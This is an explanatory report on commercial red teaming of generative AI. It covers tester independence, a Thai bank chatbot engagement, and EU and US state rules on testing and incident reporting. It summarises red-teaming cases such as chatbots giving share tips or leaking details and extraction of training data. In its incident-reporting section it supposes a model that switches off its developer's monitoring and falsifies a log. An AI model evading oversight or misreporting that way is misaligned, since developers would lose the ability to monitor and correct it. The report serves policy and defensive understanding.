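# Accountability, transparency and independence in commercial red teaming of generative AI

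## What commercial red teaming is and who answers to whom

Red teaming a generative AI system means deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses before others do. Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or computer code, usually in response to an instruction in ordinary language (a prompt). A red team might try to get a shop's chatbot to reveal a customer's address, or an image generator to draw something its makers have forbidden. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which by the 1960s had a "red team" stand in for the Soviet Union in its exercises. Computer security specialists later borrowed the term for mock attacks on networks, and AI companies borrowed it from them.

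Commercial red teaming is red teaming that an outside organisation, the service provider, does for, or by agreement with, the company responsible for the system. The developer trains the underlying model, and the deployer builds that model into its own product or service, as a bank does when it gives its staff a chatbot. The service provider attacks or evaluates the result and delivers a set of findings. Each finding documents one weakness, with a severity rating and enough evidence for someone else to reproduce it.

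Most exercises follow similar steps. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. It describes four steps: an organiser gathers a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, invites them to provoke unwanted behaviour, and analyses the evidence to reduce the misbehaviour and test later models. Participants mostly do this by writing prompts, by hand or with software. Singh and colleagues think this approach is too narrow, since red teams in other fields often also find gaps in the organisation around a system. They also ask who decides what counts as bad behaviour and whose interests the exercise protects.

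What counts as failure depends on the tester. In its report on a workshop it held in December 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) noted that a company with a product to sell may worry mainly about false statements or banned content, while national-security organisations look for society-wide harm, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. Two teams could red-team the same model and have almost no tests in common, so a client has to define failure before testing starts.

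### How it differs from a benchmark, an audit and a penetration test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to produce a score. AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025), a case study from a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology authority, describes a similar test that the consulting firm PwC ran on an internal chatbot at UOB, a Singapore bank. PwC prepared questions and reference answers about ten companies' public documents, then checked the chatbot's replies for accuracy, completeness and consistency over repeated runs. Nobody tried to trick the chatbot. Such scores allow comparison over time or between systems, but they cover only the questions on the list, and in this case PwC could not see the bank's real questions because they were confidential.

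A red team looks for problems that a fixed list of tests would leave out. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But the results do not measure safety because, as CSET points out, a red team can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none.

An audit compares what a company claims or does with a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) argues for audits on the ground that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate or their practices adequate. An auditor may use a red team's report as one piece of evidence among several. The audit and the red team can reach different conclusions, since a company may follow every procedure it promised and still run a chatbot that a patient attacker can break. Feffer and colleagues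 repeat an older warning from security work that people who treat red teaming as an audit may share less about their weak points.

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system by security experts. The result is usually fairly clear, because the testers either got into the system or did not. It is less clear with generative AI, because a chatbot can fail without any break-in, by giving advice it should not give, and reasonable people may disagree about whether it failed. A chatbot may also give different answers to the same prompt, so testers repeat their attacks and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour under stated conditions.

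Developers sometimes use "red teaming" more narrowly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reserves the term for detailed stress tests of particular safeguards. It separately lists outside groups that measure what a model can do and experts who try the model on tasks from their own field. A system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards, may therefore report a lot of outside testing but little red teaming. Questions about pay, access and publication apply to all of this testing.

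### Who does the testing

| Tester | Who pays | Who grants access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The developer or deployer, through salaries | The same company | Its managers; outsiders see what the company publishes |
| Paid firm | Usually the company whose system it tests | That company, by contract | The client; others only if the contract allows |
| Non-profit evaluator | Donors, the tested company, or both | The developer, by agreement | The developer; often the public, after the developer's review |
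| Government institute | Taxpayers | The developer, mostly by choice | The government and the developer; sometimes the public |
| Bounty hunter | The company, for each finding it accepts | The company, through the programme's terms | The company; the terms govern publication |
| Uninvited researcher | A university, a grant-maker or the researcher | Nobody; the researcher uses the public product | Whomever the researcher tells |

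The in-house team usually has the best access but the least freedom. Feffer and colleagues suspect that conflicting interests may keep such a team from ever recommending that a release be blocked. Outsiders might recommend blocking a release, but they often have no power to make it happen.

Paid firms and non-profit evaluators both work on terms that the developer sets. OpenAI has its outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and offers all of them compensation, which some decline. It says that no payment depends on the result. It also reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the non-profit evaluator METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that because developers give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Some testers told Axios that they used to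 get weeks with a model before its release and now get days.

A government institute does not need the developer's money, but it does need the developer's cooperation. Most of these institutes are scientific offices without regulatory powers; of the ten counted in a Lawfare discussion, only the EU AI Office was a regulator. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute could not verify how well the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. Transformer criticised both the testers' limited access and their lack of power, since a company that lets them test its model has no obligation to act on their findings.

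Bounty hunters are freelance researchers who collect a reward for each weakness a company accepts. They usually earn nothing for problems outside the programme's list, which influences where they look. Uninvited researchers can look wherever the public product lets them, but cannot make anyone respond. Feffer and colleagues found that developers' public reactions to such work were muted and that the weaknesses mostly persisted. In a rare exception, researchers made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data and published their findings 90 days after first notifying OpenAI. The company made the attack harder only after they published, and it also changed its terms of use to forbid the attack.

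### One engagement from request to report

KASIKORN Business Technology Group (KBTG), the technology arm of the Thai bank KASIKORNBANK, runs Jingjai, a chatbot that answers employees' questions about insurance and other benefits. The chatbot is meant to give facts but never recommendations. KBTG entered it in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a Singapore scheme in which specialist firms test other organisations' AI applications. Vulcan, a company that sells security for generative AI, tested it, and the case study *Jingjai* describes what each company did.

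KBTG, the deployer, provided the application and agreed with Vulcan on the risks worth testing. Employees write to the chatbot in Thai, in English, in a mixture of the two, and in Thai spelled with Roman letters, so the two companies included all four formats. Vulcan turned the agreed risks into attacks, ran them and reported the results. It settled on eleven threats, some of them general, such as leaks of system information and unwanted investment advice. Three were specific to Thailand: insults to the monarchy, the border dispute with Cambodia, and bias by region and income. Combining the eleven threats with 29 attack techniques and four language formats produced 1,276 test cases. Software generated the cases and Vulcan's experts reviewed them, while native speakers wrote prompts in Romanised Thai. Vulcan ran identical attacks in several separate sessions to catch intermittent failures.

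KBTG supplied no data and did not have to review the test cases, so it had little chance to influence the attacks after agreeing on the risks. Fewer than three people at Vulcan spent about two weeks in all on the work, and two people at KBTG spent about four weeks.

Attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English, though Vulcan considered the sample limited. In one Thai exchange, the chatbot answered a request for stocks to buy by naming particular shares, which a regulator could read as investment advice. In another, in Romanised Thai, it began to describe its internal workings. Attacks in Romanised Thai had a lower success rate overall, but only because the chatbot often failed to understand the question, so the figure could be mistaken for a sign of good security. The chatbot handled the monarchy and the border dispute well, but handled bias against people from rural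 areas less well. An official from Singapore's technology authority said in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) that KBTG's team had expected a routine exercise.

Under AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the results stay confidential to the deployer and the tester. A regulator receives them only if the deployer or tester requests it and the regulator agrees. Participants publish limited details in a set format. The foundation gives guidance and makes introductions but runs no tests. The scheme covers only applications and places no duties on the developer of the underlying model. After the report, KBTG was responsible for deciding what to fix and whether to keep the chatbot running. The published case study describes several failures but includes no numerical success rates or record of repairs.

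### Accountability, transparency and independence

Accountability means that an identified party must answer to another for the testing, the findings and the response to them, and face consequences if it does not. Vulcan answered to KBTG for the quality of its attacks, much as any contractor would. KBTG answered to its own management, and perhaps to its parent bank, for the repairs, but the sandbox gave outsiders no way to require them.

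Transparency means giving the client, a regulator or the public the information needed to check a claim, so the term means little unless the recipient is named. Vulcan's work was open to KBTG, partly open to the public, and closed to regulators by default.

Independence is freedom from financial, organisational and personal ties that could change what a tester looks for or reports. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* says the pilot that preceded the sandbox required only that the tester be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application. Vulcan would satisfy that rule. But Vulcan also sells guardrails (filters that block unwanted requests and answers) and live monitoring, and the case study recommends stronger controls and tighter monitoring. The advice is sensible for a chatbot that recommended shares, and there is no sign that Vulcan distorted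 its findings, but readers outside the two companies cannot check.

Accountability, transparency and independence can each exist without the others. Vulcan may give KBTG full, detailed results that remain secret. The evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have published reports on OpenAI's models with the company's approval. The public gained information, but the evaluators needed OpenAI's consent both to start work and to publish. The researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data needed no such consent, but they had no way to make OpenAI fix the problem. An in-house team can be strictly accountable to its managers and have no independence.

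### Early warnings and what has changed since

In October 2023, as governments were promoting red teaming as a remedy for AI's risks, Friedler, Singh and colleagues warned in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* against using it as a seal of approval, because an exercise can assess a system only on the tests people run. Data & Society, which published the brief, had sent researchers to the DEF CON security conference that August, where more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models in 50-minute slots. Judges accepted about half of all submissions as successful, and in more than a thousand of them a model revealed a hidden credit card number. The organisers had fixed the 21 challenges in advance, which made it easy to agree on what counted as a failure but prevented participants from discovering kinds of failure the organisers had not thought of. Friedler and colleagues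 concluded that red teaming suits well-defined flaws, provided that outsiders have access and someone has set aside resources for repairs, but that it is a poor way to judge contested qualities such as fairness.

In a 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises, covering models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and an event at DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming was for, who should do it or what to report. Two of the exercises reportedly involved six or seven months of testing before release, whereas crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task and drifted towards whatever harmful behaviour was easy to provoke. Three of the six published examples of harmful behaviour, including one that released its full set of 38,961 attacks. All six found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model, and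 readers often could not tell whether the company had dealt with what the testers found. Feffer and colleagues wrote that offering red teaming as an answer to every concern "verges on security theater". They acknowledge that they relied on public accounts, so their review is better evidence of what companies disclosed than of what they did.

Some of this has improved. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with assessors. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, it also recorded which of the outside reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the rest. Buyers are also getting help in choosing a tester. In August, Tarre's *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (2026) reported that CREST, a cybersecurity non-profit, had begun to accredit firms that test generative AI. The assessment covers a firm's expertise, methods and standards of evidence, according to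 Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, and applicants must also hold or seek CREST's accreditation for penetration testing. Singapore announced a similar scheme in May 2026 because nobody had clearly defined a qualified AI testing firm, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). In line with the 2023 warning, the terms in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* state that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe and that the buyer remains responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

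Illinois will require independent audits of the largest developers from 2028, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes. Developers' own safety frameworks have become more complete, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

Outside testers' access to models has changed least. Until recently they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before then. It wants outside evaluators to work within the developer's premises and systems, an arrangement called embedded assessment. Apollo has an interest in this, since it was preparing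 to offer such assessments. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. The pilot that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four assessors OpenAI had chosen and noted that nobody had forced the company to admit them. Because the arrangement was voluntary, OpenAI could also offer less access than Altman had promised.

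## Working out what the rules require

KBTG chose to have its chatbot tested, but the law may require other companies to test their systems, depending on what they make, how large they are and where they do business. Regulators enforce binding laws with penalties. Standards, codes and declarations are voluntary, although a client can write one into a contract and a legislature can reward companies for following one.

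Few of the rules mention red teaming. Among the laws below, only the EU's AI Act requires companies to attack their own models, and only the most powerful ones. California, New York and Illinois require developers of such models to publish what testing they do. None of the laws requires an ordinary deployer, such as a bank with a chatbot, to hire a red team.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

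Article 55 of the AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing, a term that includes red teaming. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

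The developer describes its testing in a technical file, which the AI Office can request but the public cannot. The developer can meet the testing requirement with an in-house team. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further on outside testing. No developer has to sign it. Those that do can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, while the rest have to satisfy the AI Office in some other way. Signatories write a safety framework and give the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time they release it. Besides testing the model themselves, they must have qualified independent evaluators test it, unless one of two exceptions applies:

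- For the risk in question, the model is at least as safe as another model that has already gone through the full assessment.
- The developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint one. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer decides whether an exception applies, and the AI Office can question the decision afterwards. Developers might often rely on the exception for a failed search, since outside testers already struggle to keep up with new models.

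The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, under Article 92. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, describes the Commission's March 2026 draft rules for these evaluations. They would let the Commission demand the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its answers), its hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission could also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, supported these powers but objected that the draft did not provide for publishing the results. Uuk also found the draft's independence criteria for outside experts weaker than those of the EU's medicines and food agencies.

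### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their wording. A frontier model is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The laws deal with "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident in which the model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Most of what Vulcan looked for in KBTG's chatbot, such as investment advice or bias, would fall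 outside these laws however large the developer was.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and check its safeguards. With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report, which may be part of the system card, summarising the risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by reporting that fact.

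The law becomes stricter once a developer has made a promise. If a developer's framework commits it to an outside red-team exercise before each release, skipping one is a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. A vaguer framework carries less risk, which gives companies a reason to promise little. However, clients and the public can read the framework and see whether its commitments are weak.

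Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

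New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's law closely. It requires the framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail" and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for a repeated violation. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can add further reporting rules, so developers should check for those too.

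Illinois goes furthest. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later. The duty to publish a framework also starts on 1 January 2028. The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

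The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. It does not have to attack the model. If the framework promises outside red teaming, though, the auditor has to find out whether it took place. The Act sets these conditions:

- **Independence.** Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that already earns fees from red-teaming the developer could also audit it.
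- **Competence.** The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- **Access.** The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer may insist that it reads them on the premises and may restrict note-taking.
- **Report.** The auditor describes its methods, any material departures from the rules, the developer's internal controls and any conflicts of interest among the audit staff. The lead auditor signs.
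- **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. State officials receive the redacted version too.

A developer that fails to commission the audit faces the same penalties as in New York, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers, although smaller ones also have to report incidents.

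Laws in California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report dangers to the authorities. Both laws define this group as employees, so a red teamer who works for an outside firm would probably have to rely on other laws or on the contract.

### Standards and voluntary promises

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a companion Generative AI Profile in 2024. The framework divides risk management into governing, mapping, measuring and managing. The profile applies this to twelve risks of generative AI and suggests more than 200 actions. It recommends red teaming by people who did not develop the model. A company could follow that advice by using staff from another department. NIST does not issue certificates or collect reports, so each company decides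 what records to keep.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by two international standards bodies, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits with which it governs its use of AI. A company can hire a certification body to check that system, and can lose its certificate if it stops meeting the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require red teaming, so a certified company may never have red teamed its own AI systems. The same two bodies have been drafting a separate document on red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-7.

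*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, says that without industry standards, evaluators find it hard to know what good red teaming looks like. The Online Safety Act already requires social media platforms and search services to assess the risks of the generative AI features it covers. Ofcom thought red teaming could help and said it might later recommend it in its codes of practice, but the paper is not formal guidance and requires nothing. Its suggestions include choosing measures for analysing the results and keeping open the option of cancelling a launch.

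Ofcom also pointed out a legal limit on testing. UK law makes it a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse material, so a firm that tried to get a model to produce it could face prosecution. In November 2025 the government proposed an exception for authorised testers. Anyone planning such a test would need to check the current law first.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing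 System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the government tests or records.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a public declaration of 9 November 2026 by six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Each signatory can decide when outside testing is appropriate, so the promise would be hard to enforce even if someone had the power to.

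### When red teaming is a legal defence

A test report that documents a failure also shows that the company knew about it, and an opponent in court may be able to obtain the report. A company that worries about this may test less, or ask its testers to put as little as possible in writing. Some legislatures have tried to remove this worry by giving a legal defence to companies that find their own violations.

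Texas has had such a law in force since 1 January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) bars courts from finding a defendant liable if the defendant discovers the violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The tester may be in-house or external. A company has to show that it followed NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework only if it found the violation through an internal review rather than by red teaming.

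The defence is narrower than it looks. Most of the law's prohibitions require intent. They cover, for example, deploying a system that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, or one that a company means to use for unlawful discrimination. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice by accident probably breaks none of them. The attorney general also cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, so a company hardly needs the defence for tests before launch. Before suing over a deployed system, the attorney general must give the company 60 days' notice, and cannot sue if the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies as needed.

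The defence therefore matters mainly for violations that a company cannot repair, or does not repair in time. Suppose a company estimates a 10% chance that its deployed system contains an irreparable violation that the attorney general could prove. The maximum penalty is $200,000, so the expected penalty is $20,000. If a red team would find the violation half the time, the defence saves the company $10,000 on average, which may be less than the red teaming costs. If the violation continues, the law allows a further penalty of up to $40,000 a day. Thirty more days would add up to $1.2 million to the penalty and $60,000 to the average saving.

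A company can also qualify for the defence without red teaming, if it learns of the violation through "feedback" from anyone who believes that one has occurred. Waiting for customers to complain could therefore protect it just as well. The clause on testing does not require the company to fix the violation, although knowingly leaving it in place would be a considerable risk with both the court and its customers.

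The defence probably affects record-keeping more than testing. A company that wants to use it must be able to show what it discovered, when and how, so it needs dated records of the test plan, the version of the system, the attacks and the findings. Without the defence, the company might have preferred not to keep these records. The defence would not stop a customer from using them in a lawsuit under another law, because it applies only to the attorney general's action under this one.

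Colorado had planned a more demanding version. Its 2024 AI Act would have given a defence to a company that found and cured a violation through methods such as red teaming, and that otherwise followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. This would have given companies a reason to fix violations as well as look for them. A deployer could also have shown "reasonable care" by running a risk programme in line with NIST's framework, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains.

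The Act never took effect. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, which will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law drops the defences, the duty of care and the compulsory risk-management programme, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Advice from before May 2026 may still recommend red teaming to qualify for a Colorado defence that no longer exists.

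ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes a 60-day right for companies to cure violations, which ends on 1 January 2030, and gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation. Good test records would help a company use those 60 days well, but the law gives no credit for having tested. Complying with the law also provides no defence under other laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

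### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Binding? | Red teaming | Document and readers | Outside tester | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Required | Technical file, for the AI Office on request | Not required | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Only on signatories | Part of model evaluation | Framework and model report, for the AI Office | Required, with two exceptions | Harder to show compliance with Article 55 |
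| California SB 53 | Yes | Not required | Framework and transparency report, public with redactions | Not required; developer discloses any use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from 2027 | Not required | As in California | As in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Not required | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Auditor required, tester not | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
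| Texas chapter 552 | Yes | Not required, but can provide a defence | Company's own records; attorney general may demand some | Not required | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, plus daily penalties |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes, from 2027 | Not required | Notices to consumers; records kept for three years | Not required | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| NIST framework and profile | No | Recommended | Company's own records | Optional | None |
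| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Optional | Management records, for the certification body | Optional | No certificate |
| US pre-release framework | Voluntary on paper | Government access before release | Not public | The government | No stated penalty |
| Paris Call | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Shared incident alerts | "Where appropriate" | None |

### Example: a developer with $600 million in revenue

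A hypothetical developer had $600 million in revenue in 2026, has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and sells it in the EU and all five states. It is a large frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois, and its model is well above the EU's threshold. Only the EU requires it to red-team the model. If it has signed the code of practice, it also needs independent evaluators, unless an exception applies. From 2028, Illinois requires it to have an auditor. One well-documented red-teaming exercise could be used for the EU's technical file, the states' transparency reports and, later, the audit.

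The EU has the largest penalty. Three per cent of the developer's $600 million annual revenue is $18 million, roughly the same as the €15 million alternative. A first violation in New York costs at most $1 million, or about 0.17% of that revenue. If the company has signed the Paris Call, the only consequence of breaking that promise is some embarrassment.

Now suppose that the developer learns of an incident at 10:00 on Monday, 1 March 2027, and knows at once that it is reportable.

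| Rule | When the clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Determination that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 10:00 on 4 March |
| Illinois | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 10:00 on 4 March |
| California | Discovery of the incident | 16 March |
| All three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of that risk | 10:00 on 2 March, to the police or another suitable authority |
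| EU code of practice | Developer becomes aware of the incident | 3 March for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 6 March for a serious cybersecurity breach; 11 March for a death; 16 March for other serious harm |

The time between belief and discovery can use up the whole 72 hours. Illinois counts from belief, so if engineers saw convincing signs at 10:00 on Friday, 26 February, and confirmed them at 10:00 on Monday, the report would be due at the moment of confirmation. New York's Act gives both starting points without saying which takes priority, so a careful company would count from the earlier one. California does not define "discovering". A contract with a service provider should therefore require testers to report serious suspicions immediately, without waiting for their final report.

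The developer also has to work out whether the incident is reportable at all. The three states use the same four categories of "critical safety incident":

1. someone gains access to the model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury;
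4. the model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Most red-team findings are not incidents under this definition. If an outside tester gets the model to explain how to make a biological weapon, the finding is serious, but the states require no incident report because nobody has come to harm. The states also require no report if thieves copy the weights and nobody is hurt, whereas the EU code requires signatories to report a serious breach of this kind within five days.

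Deception during a test is harder to classify. For example, a model might switch off its developer's monitoring and falsify a log. The exemption applies if the testers designed the exercise to elicit that kind of deception, but it may not apply if they were only measuring how well the model writes code. The developer would then have to decide whether the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it might have 72 hours to do so. A test plan, written beforehand, that states which behaviours each exercise is meant to provoke would help settle whether the exemption applies.

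The developer, not the tester, must report incidents. All three states must also set up a way for the public to report them, which an outside tester could in principle use if its contract allows. The public will learn little from either kind of report. In California, the reports are exempt from public-records requests, and officials may pass them to legislators and the governor with companies' trade secrets removed, as CalMatters (2025) reported. The public may learn more from the annual summaries, which combine incidents and leave out names. California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists California's first summary as due to the legislature on 1 January 2027. New York's is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that.

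### Example: a bank with a chatbot

Suppose an American bank builds another company's model into a chatbot for its customers in Texas and Colorado. The bank has not trained a frontier model, so the California, New York and Illinois laws described above place no duties on it, and Article 55 would apply only to the model's developer.

US federal guidance on model risk does not specify how often a bank should red-team its chatbot or who should do it. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other federal agencies replaced the guidance that banks had used for 15 years. The new version, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), leaves out generative AI because, OCC explains, the technology is new and changing quickly. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks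 still have to govern these tools. That seems right, since consumer-protection and anti-discrimination laws apply whichever technology a bank uses.

Whether the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to a chatbot depends on what the chatbot does. The bill regulates technology that materially influences "consequential decisions", including decisions about access to financial or lending services. It excludes a chatbot that only gives information or recommendations, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and that an acceptable-use policy forbids using its output for them. A chatbot that explains a bank's opening hours and mortgage products can meet both conditions.

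Under Colorado's new AI law, a bank that uses a chatbot to score loan applicants must tell customers that it uses such technology. If the technology materially influences a refusal, the bank must explain its role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a person with the authority to change the decision. It must keep records that demonstrate compliance for at least three years. Notices that the bank already sends under federal credit law can meet the notice requirements if they contain the same information. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) points out that the new Act doesn't include the repealed Act's conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies. A bank that relied on an exemption therefore needs to check its obligations again.

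None of this requires the bank to red-team, but a red team can check whether the chatbot does anything that could make it a regulated system. The team might pose as a customer and press the chatbot to say whether the bank would approve a loan. If the chatbot answers, and staff start to rely on those answers, the bank may have a regulated system it didn't plan for.

Texas law treats a federally insured bank as complying with the section on discrimination if the bank complies with all banking laws. That protection does not cover the other prohibitions, such as the one on encouraging self-harm. For those, the bank could use the red-team defence if it had records to support it.

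If the bank discovers on 1 March 2027 that its chatbot has revealed a customer's address, the three frontier laws do not require it to report the incident. Privacy and banking law may still require a report, with different definitions and deadlines. The bank should also tell the model's developer, which may be able to fix the cause. Its contract with the developer should name a person to contact.

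## Agreeing the scope, access and right to publish

Before a bank red-teams its chatbot, it has to sign a contract with the testers that sets out which system they attack, what else they may look at and whom they may tell about the results. Developers sign similar agreements with outside evaluators. Even skilled testers can learn very little under bad terms, so anyone judging their report needs to know the terms as well as the findings.

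| Term | Usual choices | Sign that it has hollowed out the test |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Mid-training, near-final or released | The company changes the system afterwards and still cites the result |
| Risks in scope | A fixed list, or a list plus freedom to follow surprises | The list omits the risk that most worries customers or regulators |
| Time | Fixed, flexible or continuous | The release date comes before the testers can report |
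| Depth of access | Prompts only, some of the model's workings, or everything | The report draws conclusions about things the testers could not inspect |
| Staff approval | Security and conflict checks, or an open veto | The company rejects a tester who has criticised it |
| Confidentiality | Named secrets, or everything | The testers may not reveal what the contract forbids them to say |
| Payment | None, costs only or a fixed fee | Part of the fee depends on the result |
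| Redaction | Named categories, or anything non-public | The company removes findings because they are unfavourable |
| Publication delay | None, a fixed period for repairs, or until the company agrees | The delay has no end date |
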